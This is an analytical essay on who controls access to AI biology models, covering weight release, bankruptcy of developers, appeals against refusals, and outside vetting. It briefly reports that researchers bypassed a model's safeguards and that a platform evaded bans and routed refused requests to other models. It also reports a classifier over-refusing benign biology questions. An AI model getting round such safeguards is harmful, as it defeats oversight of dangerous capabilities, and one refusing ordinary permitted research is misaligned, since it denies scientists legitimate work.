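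The block therefore mainly affects people who rely on Biohub's servers, including honest virologists who may wait a month for permission. Before the release, the host had a record of everyone who used ESMC 6B through the API. Carter and Butchello value managed access partly because it provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, and Biohub gave up that basis for oversight of downloaded copies when it released the weights. If Biohub's risk assessment was right, science gained a lot and the public lost very little, but Biohub can't recall the weights if the assessment was wrong.

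### Whether the users' records moved too

According to its *Privacy Policy*, EvolutionaryScale collected users' names, employers, research objectives and, in some cases, passport numbers, partly for identity checks. Under its *Terms of Use* (2025) for unpaid, non-commercial use of the API, the company stored everything users entered and the model returned. Users also had to disclose any work with "sequences of concern".

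EvolutionaryScale could transfer its contracts without users' consent, and its privacy policy allowed it to hand over personal data in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy. Unpaid users also gave it and its successors a permanent, transferable licence to use and commercialise the sequences they entered. A drug company could therefore have bought the right to use an unpublished protein that a university laboratory had sent to EvolutionaryScale.

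It is less clear what Biohub received, because descriptions of the deal differ. Gunderson Dettmer called it a "strategic transaction", while Latent Space's podcast page *ESM* calls it an acquisition. If Biohub bought the whole company, the contracts and logs would normally have stayed with that company under its new owner. If it bought selected assets, only the records included in the sale would have moved. Neither party seems to have said publicly which kind of deal it was, or what happened to the old logs.

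The position is clearer for new users. Biohub's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover the platform and its models, and its *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows Biohub to store the sequences people submit and the results. Biohub shares personal information with affiliates but says these don't include Meta. It also reserves the right to share that information if Biohub itself is sold or liquidated, so the same question could come up again.

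### When creditors decide

EvolutionaryScale's buyer wanted to share its models. In a bankruptcy, however, the people running the sale have to raise money for creditors, and a model's weights and user records may be the company's most valuable remaining assets.

The pressure to approve risky customers starts before a developer fails. If the $100 million start-up in the earlier hypothetical has only $2 million left to lose, the highest chance of misuse it would accept from an applicant rises from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 40. It may also have laid off the staff who vet applicants.

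US law lets a court approve a sale of a bankrupt developer's assets free of most old claims against them. An ordinary promise to vet users could disappear in such a sale unless the buyer agreed to take it on. Users of a hosted model don't have much protection either. A customer with a software license can often keep using the software when the bankrupt owner abandons the contract, but the owner doesn't have to keep a service running. A laboratory that had paid for a year's access would probably have to claim its money back as an unsecured creditor.

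When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its data on about 15 million customers went up for sale. The drug company Regeneron first won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of $256 million. After another round, 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with a bid of $305 million, made through a non-profit, the TTAM Research Institute.

The court appointed an independent ombudsman to examine how the sale would affect customers' privacy. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company selling genetic data without customers' consent, and about 1.9 million customers asked it to delete their data. TTAM promised to honour the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data at any time and set up a privacy advisory board. The judge approved the sale in June 2025 over remaining objections from California and other states, without requiring each customer to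 opt in.

Customers got real protection, but much of it came from promises by the buyer and pressure from state governments. The highest bidder was also a non-profit willing to make those promises, so the judge never had to choose between more money for creditors and better protection for customers.

Users of a biology model would have a weaker case. The Bankruptcy Code's rule on selling personal information applies when the bankrupt company's privacy policy forbade the transfer, and EvolutionaryScale's policy allowed it. The rule also covers only information that people gave for personal, family or household purposes, so it wouldn't protect a biotechnology company's unpublished protein sequences, even if they were valuable to a competitor. The biotechnology company would have to rely on its contract or on trade secret law.

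In a US bankruptcy, the ombudsman's job is to protect consumers' privacy, and nobody has a similar job for people whom misuse of a model might harm. A public authority could ask the court to hear it. The US government can review some sales to foreign buyers on national security grounds. In Midlantic v. New Jersey (1986), which concerned a bankrupt company's contaminated waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a law that protects the public from identified hazards. But the ruling only helps if such a law exists, and it concerns abandoning property rather than selling it, as a trustee might do with model weights.

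### Retirement and new terms

A financially healthy company can also end access. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that researchers had used in around a hundred papers. It kept the model available to researchers after they protested. If a biological model were withdrawn this way, a biologist halfway through ranking 10,000 protein designs might not be able to compare a replacement model's scores with the first 5,000.

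Developers can reduce this problem by giving each version a fixed name and keeping old versions running. Biohub's software guide shows users how to call a version of ESMC from December 2024. However, EvolutionaryScale's terms allowed the company to discontinue any part of the service without liability.

It could also change the terms at any time and treat continued use as consent. Biohub reserves a similar right in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). A developer needs some of this freedom because it may have to block a newly discovered danger quickly. But it can use the same clause to introduce a fee or exclude companies, and a researcher who has built a project around the model can't easily refuse.

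People who download weights are in a stronger position. Early users of ESM3-open were limited to non-commercial use, but the new licence has removed that restriction. Biohub could put future versions under stricter terms, but people could keep using and sharing the copies they already had.

### When a government steps in

A government order can also end access to a model, whatever the developer's finances. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to sort millions of users by citizenship. Even a well-vetted American laboratory lost access, and the order alone would still have barred any foreign nationals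 on its staff.

Cybersecurity, not biology, prompted the controls. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic pointed out that other models could find the same weaknesses. It trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the method more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls. Anthropic planned to bring Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of US organisations, after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

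In this case researchers lost access while the safeguards became stronger, the reverse of what happened with ESMC 6B. The episode also shows that developers can't always keep a promise of access. Even if Anthropic had had plenty of money and the fairest access rules in the industry, a biologist in Copenhagen would still have lost the model overnight. Someone running Boltz-2 on a university computer would have been unaffected.

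### Planning for the end

The right plan depends on how dangerous the model is. For a low-risk model, a developer can promise to publish the weights if it stops hosting them. This costs almost nothing and lets scientists keep using the model indefinitely. For a model near the top of Carter and Butchello's scale, publication would be the worst outcome. The developer should arrange for a trusted organisation to take over the model or, if there is none, for someone to verify that the developer has deleted every copy.

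Business software customers usually protect themselves against these events through escrow. The developer deposits a copy of the software with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customers if the developer stops supporting it. Doing the same with a dangerous biology model would preserve access but remove the safeguards, because each customer would receive the weights. The agent should instead release the weights only to a successor host that has agreed to run the same checks. The deposit would also have to include the screening software, the vetting rules and enough instructions for the new host to operate everything without the developer's help.

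US courts often refuse to enforce contract clauses triggered by bankruptcy, so it would be safer to give the successor a licence from the start and let it step in when the service has been down for, say, two weeks. Escrow also creates another copy that thieves could steal. It wouldn't have helped during the Fable 5 suspension, because an American successor would have had to obey the same order.

A successor needs to be named while the developer is still healthy. It shouldn't compete with the users, and it needs adequate computers and staff, which some US national laboratories say they have. The developer and successor should agree in advance on what happens to users' records. The successor needs to know whom the developer approved, whom it refused and which requests raised alarms. It probably doesn't need every harmless protein sequence that users entered, and deleting those would leave less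 for a future buyer to exploit.

A successor agreement could still fail if the owner sold the weights to someone else first. The most reliable protection would be a law that applies to whoever holds the weights. The United States already regulates dangerous pathogens this way. A laboratory that holds a listed agent has to register, and it generally needs government approval to transfer the agent to another registered laboratory. These rules still apply if the laboratory goes bankrupt. There seems to be no equivalent for the weights of a model trained on data about those pathogens, so for now a seller would have to write safeguard duties into the sale contract and give someone, such as a regulator or the successor host, the right to enforce them.

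Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and has promised to preserve the weights for as long as the company exists. Sixty days is short for a laboratory project that runs for a year, and the promise to preserve the weights would lapse if the company failed, which is when users would need it most. Six months' notice would be more reasonable for a specialised model with no close substitute. Developers should still be able to suspend a model immediately if they discover a danger, but they should have to state what the danger is. Otherwise a company that wanted to save money could call a retirement a safety measure and skip the notice.

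Someone has to pay for those six months, possibly after the developer has run out of money. Suppose the model runs on eight chips at $4 an hour each, and two people handle vetting and security at $100,000 each for the half-year. With computing at about $140,000, the total would be $340,000, or $3,400 for each of 100 customers. The total is under 0.3% of what EvolutionaryScale raised in its seed round. The developer would have to put the money in a trust or buy a guarantee, because creditors could otherwise claim it.

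Paying customers should cover most of the cost of continued access, since they benefit from it. Drug companies can already ask for guarantees of continued access when they sign a contract, but academics on free accounts have nothing to bargain with. There is a good case for governments or foundations to pay for keeping dangerous weights secure, because most of the people this protects will never be customers.

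A start-up could probably afford $340,000, but it might object more to a lower sale price. Suppose a drug company would pay $20 million for the weights if it could keep them to itself, but only $5 million if it had to keep serving its competitors. That duty would cost the start-up's owners $15 million. If the start-up were insolvent, its creditors would bear much of that loss, so lenders might charge more or refuse to lend. Founders may also worry that planning for failure will put off investors.

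These objections are reasonable when the model is harmless and has close substitutes, and a young company working on one shouldn't need much more than a promise to publish. They are much weaker when the model could help someone make a pathogen, because part of the $15 million would come from leaving other people exposed to that danger. Investors and grant-makers could require a plan before they provide funding, while the owners still need it and nobody has offered to buy the weights.

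## Who can check or overturn a developer's decision

A laboratory that a developer turns away could ask for the reasons, or appeal. An outside auditor could compare its application with others, and public statistics could show whether similar laboratories are usually given access. Developers provide some of these checks to people whose accounts they close, but much less to people whose applications for a restricted biology model they reject. Neither American nor European law seems to give rejected applicants a right to more.

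### What developers tell people they refuse

Software probably refuses far more people than human reviewers do, and users haven't always been notified. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Anthropic promised only after a backlash in June 2026 to tell users when it rejected a request or passed it to a weaker model. Without a notice, a scientist might trust a weaker model's answer or blame their own question. Even with one, the scientist can't tell a sensible refusal from a mistake, because the notice doesn't explain what triggered the classifier.

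People who apply for access may not learn why a developer rejected them. Anthropic has sole discretion over whom it accepts into its AI for Science Program, which gives researchers free credits to use its models, just as Google has sole discretion over access to AlphaFold 3's weights. Under the program's rules, which Anthropic updated in August 2026, applications compete on merit and also go through a biosecurity assessment. Anthropic's decisions are "final and binding", and it has no duty to explain a rejection, so an unsuccessful applicant may not know whether the project seemed weak or dangerous.

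Applicants also give up the right to seek a court order against the company, as far as the law permits. They can recover at most $1,000 or the value of any credits they received, whichever is less. These terms are less harsh than they sound, because the programme gives away credits and a rejected researcher may still be able to pay for access.

Applicants must also accept that Anthropic may already have developed something similar to their proposal, and waive any claim based on the similarity. Competition organisers often ask for this, since otherwise anyone with a similar idea could sue. But Anthropic now has its own biology laboratory, so an applicant may be describing unpublished research to a competitor.

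### Appeals to the same company

Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users can appeal an account closure by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team. That team also designs and runs the systems that detect violations, so it is reviewing its own work. OpenAI's general terms similarly let users appeal a suspension to the company's own support staff.

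The table combines Anthropic's published figures on these appeals for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the next six months (Anthropic, 2025), and late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Only about 3% of appeals succeeded over these 18 months. That could mean Anthropic's bans are very accurate, or that the team tends to agree with its own earlier decisions. Most of the accounts presumably belonged to spammers and fraudsters, who have little to lose by appealing. The figures don't separate out biology, so they would look much the same even if Anthropic had wrongly banned every virologist who used Claude.

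An appeal against a ban also doesn't help someone who never got access. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether a laboratory that fails its vetting for Mythos can request a review. Rejected applicants can presumably write to the company, and a large customer could complain to its account manager, but a small laboratory doesn't have one.

If the US government denies a scientist access to a listed dangerous pathogen, the scientist can appeal in writing to the responsible department. The government has no competing product and earns nothing from approvals. It seems odd that a scientist has a stronger right to appeal when refused a pathogen than when refused software that helps to study it.

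### Audits and public figures

AI companies often bring in outside specialists, such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, to test what their models can do in biology, according to The Irish Times. These tests can show whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, but not whether the developer applies the restrictions fairly.

Outsiders can publicly disagree with a developer, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did with one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the company's argument in February 2026 about the risks of AI doing AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size, framing and imprecise questions of a survey on how people used the model. No developer appears to have published a comparable review of its decisions to approve or refuse access.

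Such an audit wouldn't be especially hard to design. An auditor could draw 200 past applications, hide the applicants' names and commercial ties, and ask outside experts to rate the risk of each. Suppose the experts rate all 200 as similarly risky, but the developer refused 15 of the 50 applications from its competitors and 15 of the other 150. The refusal rate would be 30% for competitors and 10% for everyone else, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such samples. The gap wouldn't prove bad faith, but the developer would need to explain it.

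Public statistics would be cheaper, though outsiders couldn't check them without an audit. When Anthropic introduced its Transparency Hub, it reported bans, appeals, overturned bans, reports of child abuse material and government requests for data, but not applications for restricted access. A developer could publish how many of these applications it received and refused, how long decisions took, and whether universities or small companies did worse than large drug makers.

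### The accounts that Anthropic closed

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed account so far of a developer acting against working biologists. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, three about viruses (chikungunya, bird flu and the family that includes smallpox) and two about toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts but didn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

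None of them had applied to a trusted access programme. They were using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the company's more widely available models, and had got around its block on certain countries. At least some had connected through resellers or hidden their identities.

#### What the company could see

Anthropic could see a great deal in the chikungunya case. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The company read the proposal and found that the work would take place at a military research institute, although the researchers appeared to be civilians. Investigators then traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. They could also read the platform developer's code, because Claude had written much of it.

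In the bird flu case, Anthropic had thousands of messages exchanged over several weeks. It inferred from the labels on the researcher's data that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. One of the toxin researchers had used Claude to write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme and told it to keep the descriptions vague.

But Anthropic couldn't see what happened in the laboratories or establish why anyone was doing the work. It also couldn't see the content of some of the chikungunya platform's traffic, because that traffic ran through a service that doesn't retain data.

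The company also ran a wider search of 30 days of activity from institutions linked to what it calls adversarial states. It described most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found as ordinary civilian science, so an earlier NBC Palm Springs report that presented all 35 as potential concerns was too alarming.

#### What the scientists could contest

A banned scientist could presumably use Anthropic's ordinary appeal form. But in the two toxin cases, the company's formal ground for acting is evasion of its regional restrictions, so an appeal would depend on where the scientist was. Someone in a blocked country would lose even if the research was harmless, and the company would not have to defend its judgment about the biology.

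The scientists might have disputed that judgment. The proposal on the smallpox family, for example, was explicitly about weakening a virus, which is partly why Anthropic's classifier allowed it. A scientist might also have explained that a military hospital runs the institute, or that vague progress reports protected a patent. These last two explanations are hypothetical and could be false, but an appeal about location gives nobody a reason to check them.

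In May 2026 there was no obvious legitimate way to get access for biology work. The help pages collected in Anthropic's *Safeguards* described a verification programme for cybersecurity but none for biology. Anthropic opened a biology programme in September, though it wouldn't help people in countries the company doesn't serve.

The platform's operator regained access within days by using new identities, so it didn't need an appeal. A ban therefore does the most harm to scientists who obey it.

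#### Who was told

Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and with other AI companies whose models the platform used. It doesn't say which authorities it told or what they did. It also doesn't mention telling the scientists' institutions, whose biosafety committees were well placed to judge whether the work was properly supervised. Contacting an institution might have been useless if it was part of a weapons programme, and might otherwise have endangered the scientist.

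Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries from the public because identifying them could expose them to harm. That was probably right, since it wasn't accusing them of anything, but as a result no institution can come forward to confirm or dispute the account. The National (2026) quotes an X user with no special knowledge who complained, correctly, that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified".

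#### Critics and defenders

Several specialists thought the cases looked fairly ordinary. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that all the pathogens were existing public health threats. Military involvement isn't proof of a weapons programme, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence about the country before drawing a conclusion. According to *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, on the Greek news site Dnews, the virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology.

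John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that companies were making value judgments for society without "any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight" (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

The best argument for the developer's decision is that the scientists hid who they were. Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of risky virus research, asks in the commentary *Anthropic Park 2* why conscientious researchers doing basic science would do that. Wain-Hobson also doubts that academics would decide better, because they disagree so widely that any consensus would come too late. Koblentz accepted that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but added that scientists may simply want the best tools for their careers. These scientists couldn't have used Claude openly from a blocked country, so hiding their location is weak evidence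 of any other motive. The need to get around the block is a less likely explanation for their requests for vague descriptions of a toxin.

Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two former US officials read Anthropic's report before its release and supported it. One of them, Andrew Weber, described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic had not said this, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research. Outside review of a finished report is a weak check if a reviewer is more certain afterwards than the investigators.

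Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar complaining that the public depends on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. His concern is that companies have no obligation to use their power over research, which could be true even if, as Thickstun worries, they have too much of it.

Anthropic stood to gain from the report's conclusion that trusted access programmes were the only safe way to offer the strongest biology capabilities, because it launched its own programme that month. The evidence partly supports this conclusion, since three of the five cases mostly got past the classifier, which can't detect intent. Anthropic also disclosed that its bans hadn't kept the platform out, even though this reflected badly on the company. But Anthropic selected and interpreted the cases, and it holds all the records.

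### What the law requires

Three laws or codes cover the most powerful AI models. They regulate how developers manage catastrophic risks but barely address who gets access to the models. The table shows the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which each applies, and includes the US order that preceded them.

| Rule | Training threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
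| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | 10^25 | Voluntary way to meet duties that began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023, general models | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023, biological sequence models | 10^23 | Revoked in January 2025 |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and describe the general restrictions on a new model's use. An applicant could learn the general rules, but has no right to a reason for a refusal or to an appeal. The five cases in Anthropic's report probably didn't count as incidents under the law, because its definition mostly requires death, injury or a loss of control over the model.

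Gounder wrote that no US law required Anthropic to build its biology classifier or publish its report. That seems right, but if a large developer promises a classifier in its SB 53 plan for a covered model, California can fine it for breaking the promise.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their covered models. A developer that invented a biosecurity reason for refusing a competitor might conceivably break this rule. Nobody seems to have tested this theory, and the competitor would have to persuade the state's attorney general to bring the case. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on safety plans and incident reports, and it doesn't regulate individual refusals either.

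The EU code lists limiting API access to vetted users among the ways to reduce a model's risks, which encourages developers to act as gatekeepers. Under the code, developers should also give independent evaluators free access to their models and publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators. Safety researchers are therefore in a somewhat better position than vaccine researchers, for whom the code has no similar provision.

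#### Why specialised models fall outside

EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3 with about 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of the training-compute threshold in California and New York and a tenth of the EU's. Evo 2 used roughly twice as many. Most specialised biology models are far smaller than either.

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't be enough, because these rules are for general-purpose models. SB 53 covers models trained on broad data that can do many distinct tasks, and a model that handles only proteins probably doesn't qualify. Its main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which few makers of specialised models have. The European Commission can classify a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk, and an article mentioned earlier argues for treating ESM3 this way, but someone would first have to show that ESM3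 is general-purpose.

President Biden's 2023 order was the exception. It set a reporting threshold of 10^23 training operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. ESM3 used about ten times that many. Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. They didn't have to report whom they gave access to, so the order wouldn't have helped a rejected laboratory, but it would have given officials some knowledge of models that are now almost entirely unregulated.

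President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no later federal rule seems to have replaced the biological threshold. In September 2026 Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that no US government policy required developers to assess frontier or biological models for national security risks. The White House issued another order on AI in June 2026. Anthropic helped shape it during ten weeks of discussions, according to TheStreet (2026). The order could lead to official recognition of a common standard for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, but that standard would not cover whom developers should give access to their models.

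Britain has no law on access to biology models, and its guidance on screening DNA orders is voluntary. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require DNA suppliers to check orders and customers. Like the British guidance, this requirement covers physical material and would leave developers to decide who can use their models.

Computing power is a poor measure of biological danger because a small model trained on certain laboratory data could be riskier than a huge one trained on harmless proteins. A rule based on data would need a list of dangerous data, but in February 2026 the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu said there was no expert-backed guidance on what to include. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), which quotes Pannu, also reports that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

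#### Rights from other laws

The EU's Digital Services Act is not a biosecurity law, but it may help some European users because it requires companies that host users' content to explain why they suspend an account over that content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) provides moderation data for the services the company considers covered. But it is unsettled whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content, and refusing an application for access isn't the same as suspending an account.

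European data protection law also lets people request human review of a decision made by software alone if it seriously affects them. A scientist in Paris might use this right if a classifier closed their account. The right protects individuals rather than companies, and wouldn't apply if an employee had made the decision.

Governments have more power to block access to a model than to require it. The US order that interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 19 days, according to TheStreet. Apart from the competition cases discussed earlier, which take years, no authority seems able to order a developer to give access to a scientist it has wrongly refused.

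### Why mistakes stay hidden

Developers can make two kinds of mistake. They can refuse someone harmless or approve someone dangerous, and both are hard to observe.

Serious misuse is so rare that a developer's clean record proves little. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 applicants a year, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of misusing the model, roughly society's limit in the earlier invented example. That developer has about a 90% chance of going five years without an incident. A developer that accepts applicants ten times as risky still has about a 37% chance. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 50,000, the first developer would need about 150,000 approvals without misuse, which would take 150 years. This also assumes that someone would notice every misuse and trace it to the model.

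Wrongful refusals are probably much more common, but they leave little evidence, because the experiment doesn't happen and nobody can point to the vaccine it might have produced. Rejected scientists also have reasons to keep quiet. Complaining publicly would tell colleagues and funders that the company had considered their work too dangerous, and it might annoy the company, whose help they'll want later. Wain-Hobson noticed how few virologists commented on Anthropic's report, although three of its five cases involved viruses.

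The launch of Fable 5 was different because its classifier refused so many people at once. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the classifier blocked ordinary questions about health and coursework. Park reports that fallbacks on benign queries fell 85% after the August retraining, so the old classifier had wrongly diverted nearly seven harmless questions for every one that the new classifier diverts. Users could compare examples, and Anthropic could measure the problem by running a large set of harmless questions through the classifier.

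A developer can't test its vetting programme by running thousands of harmless laboratories through its reviewers, and each applicant sees only one decision. The developer could send in test applications, much as researchers have sent test orders to DNA suppliers. It could also have a second reviewer reconsider a random sample of refusals without knowing the first decision. These methods would find careless reviewing more reliably than they would find bias, because a second reviewer with the same employer has the same interests.

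### What developers can safely disclose

Developers have a serious reason to say little about their access decisions. Someone planning harm could tailor an application to published criteria, or use each explanation of a refusal to improve the next attempt. In the chikungunya case, even refusals without explanations gave the platform's developer useful information. The developer knew which requests Claude refused, sent them to more permissive models instead, and ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude.

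A disclosure helps a malicious applicant more if they can act on it. An applicant who knows which words trigger a classifier can very easily avoid them, but knowing that a reviewer will phone the biosafety officer at a real institute doesn't make it much easier to provide one.

| Disclosure | Use to an honest applicant | Use to a malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and approvals that applicants need | Can prepare them, or not waste time applying | Small if they are hard to forge |
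| General reason for refusal: identity, institution, project, country or commercial terms | Knows what to correct or contest | Usually small |
| Yearly numbers of applications, refusals and appeals | Can see how similar applicants did | Almost none, unless a group is tiny |
| Exact requests that a classifier blocks | Can rephrase harmless questions | Large |
| Behaviour that led to an investigation | Can explain it | Large |

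Banking has dealt with a similar problem. US lenders generally have to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit. This protects honest borrowers, although a fraudster could also learn from the reasons. But a bank that reports a customer to the authorities for suspicious activity is not allowed to tell the customer, because that would warn a suspected criminal.

A developer could do much the same, giving most applicants a general reason for refusal and sharing sensitive details only with a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. In the few cases where it suspects real harm, it could refuse without giving the applicant a reason, as long as someone outside the company could later examine the file. Without that review, citing security would become the easiest way to refuse anyone.

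When a developer refuses access for commercial reasons, keeping the reason secret has no security value, because telling a drug company that the terms exclude competitors doesn't help anyone make a pathogen. A developer could also publish how many of the applicants it refused on safety grounds were working on the same diseases as its own scientists. If publishing that figure would reveal an unannounced research programme, the developer could show it to an auditor in confidence.

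## Ways to take the decision away from the seller

Audits and published figures can expose a biased decision after the developer has made it. A stronger remedy is to give the decision, or part of it, to someone with less to gain. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that leaves the developer the most control. The last column refers to the four interests that can distort access decisions: revenue, rivalry, the firm's survival and freedom from scrutiny.

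| Option | Who decides | Who pays | What information must move | Interests that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wall | The developer's safety staff | The developer | The application, without the fee or the sales team's comments | Survival, freedom from scrutiny and much of rivalry |
| Recusal | An outsider, but only when the applicant is a rival | The developer | The applicant's field and the developer's own drug programmes, so that someone can compare them | Revenue, survival and freedom from scrutiny |
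| Appeals panel | The developer first, then outsiders | The developer, ideally through a trust | The full file and the reasons for refusal | Revenue and survival |
| Outside vetting | An outside body | Developers, the public or both | Applications, and later any alarms about users | Survival; revenue and rivalry can still affect prices and service |
| Separate host | The host | Funders, users or the developer | Weights, safety software and user records | The developer's wish to keep the model to itself, plus any interests the host has |

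### A wall inside the company

A developer can separate the staff who vet applicants from the staff who sell to them. The vetting staff would report to someone outside the sales department, earn no bonus tied to revenue, and review each application without seeing the fee. OpenAI invites institutions interested in GPT-Rosalind to contact its sales team, so under this arrangement it would have to send those applications by another route.

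Investment banks have tried this. During the stock market boom of the late 1990s, their analysts recommended shares in companies that the banks wanted as clients. Ten firms settled with US regulators in 2003 for about $1.4 billion, and agreed to separate research from investment banking and to stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay. A 2009 study by the finance researcher Ohad Kadan and three colleagues found that analysts whose banks had done business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to give it a negative rating.

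An AI developer's wall would probably achieve less than a bank's. Share prices eventually show whether an analyst was too optimistic, but nobody can measure an applicant's true chance of misusing a model. Regulators could also punish a bank that broke the rules, while nobody outside the AI company would police its wall.

Vetting decisions are also harder to shield from the developer's rivalry with applicants than from its interest in revenue. The vetting staff would have to be separate from the developer's own drug researchers, who in a small company may be the only people able to judge whether a project makes biological sense. Separating staff doesn't remove the pressure to stay in business, because everyone at a start-up with six months of cash left knows that it needs customers.

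### Handing over applications from rivals

A reviewer who owns shares in an applicant's competitor can recuse themselves and pass the application to a colleague. But if the developer itself competes with the applicant, every colleague also works for a competitor, so recusal works only if someone outside the company makes the decision.

Somebody also has to notice the conflict. US federal judges must step aside from any case involving a company whose shares they own, yet the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that 131 judges had heard 685 such cases since 2010. Judges can check which shares they own, but a developer's reviewers may not know about an unannounced drug programme. Telling them about it would give them a reason to be biased.

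An outside law firm could avoid this problem by keeping a confidential list of the developer's programmes and sending any application in an overlapping field to an independent reviewer. An applicant who learned that their application had gone to the reviewer could guess that the developer was working on the same disease, so the firm should also send the reviewer some unrelated applications, chosen at random.

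This would be cheap. If 50 of a developer's 200 applicants were competitors and a review cost $500, the outside reviews would cost $25,000, plus the law firm's fees. Deciding who counts as a competitor is harder. Anthropic says it doesn't compete with drug companies, so under a narrow rule it might never have to hand over an application. A better rule would also cover the interests of sister companies, large investors and directors, such as the Novartis chief executive on Anthropic's board.

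Most paying customers aren't rivals, though, so the developer would go on deciding their applications itself, with the same reasons to be lax.

### An outside appeals panel

A developer could keep making the first decision about access and let outsiders overturn its refusals. Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, does something similar for posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and later promised another $150 million, so it can't stop the members' pay over one unwelcome ruling. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts but can reject its policy advice.

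A biology panel could probably hear every appeal, unlike the Oversight Board, which hears only a tiny share of those it receives. If a developer refused 100 of 1,000 applicants a year and half of those refused appealed, the panel would have about one case a week. It would need the complete file, including any security concerns that the developer couldn't share with the applicant, so its members would have to promise confidentiality. They would also have to declare any ties to the developer or the applicant.

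An appeals panel would hear only from applicants who were refused, since nobody appeals against an approval. It would therefore do little to counter the developer's financial incentive to approve applicants, and might strengthen it, since a developer that approved everyone would never lose an appeal. The panel could also review a random sample of approvals to catch those that were too lax.

A developer could still hurt a competitor by taking months to answer. The panel should be able to treat silence as a refusal after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days.

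### Outside vetting on the developer's servers

Under this option the developer keeps and runs the model, but someone else decides who can use it. Drug companies have done this with clinical trial data, which outside researchers want so they can check published results and run new analyses. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson gave the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project authority to decide who could use data from its trials. The company funds the work. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* reports that two medical technology companies, Medtronic and SI-BONE, also shared data through YODA, and that Bristol Myers Squibb used a similar project at Duke University.

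By 27 August 2018, researchers could request data from 270 Johnson & Johnson trials, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. They had sent 161 preliminary inquiries asking whether the data they wanted were available. The median wait for a reply was 15 days, but a quarter of replies took about six weeks or longer.

Those inquiries covered 207 trials, and researchers could go on to request data from 124 of them. Many of the others had ended too recently, were still awaiting regulatory approval or fell outside the scheme. For 11 trials, a partner of the company had not agreed to share the data. An outside body can therefore vet applicants neutrally and still have no say over which data are available. These figures cover only the preliminary stage, so they don't show how often YODA refused a formal request.

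YODA also refuses data requests made for litigation or "for commercial interests", according to the data-sharing statement in the trial paper *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*. Johnson & Johnson could therefore give up control without helping its competitors, which presumably made the decision much easier.

#### Vetting by regulators

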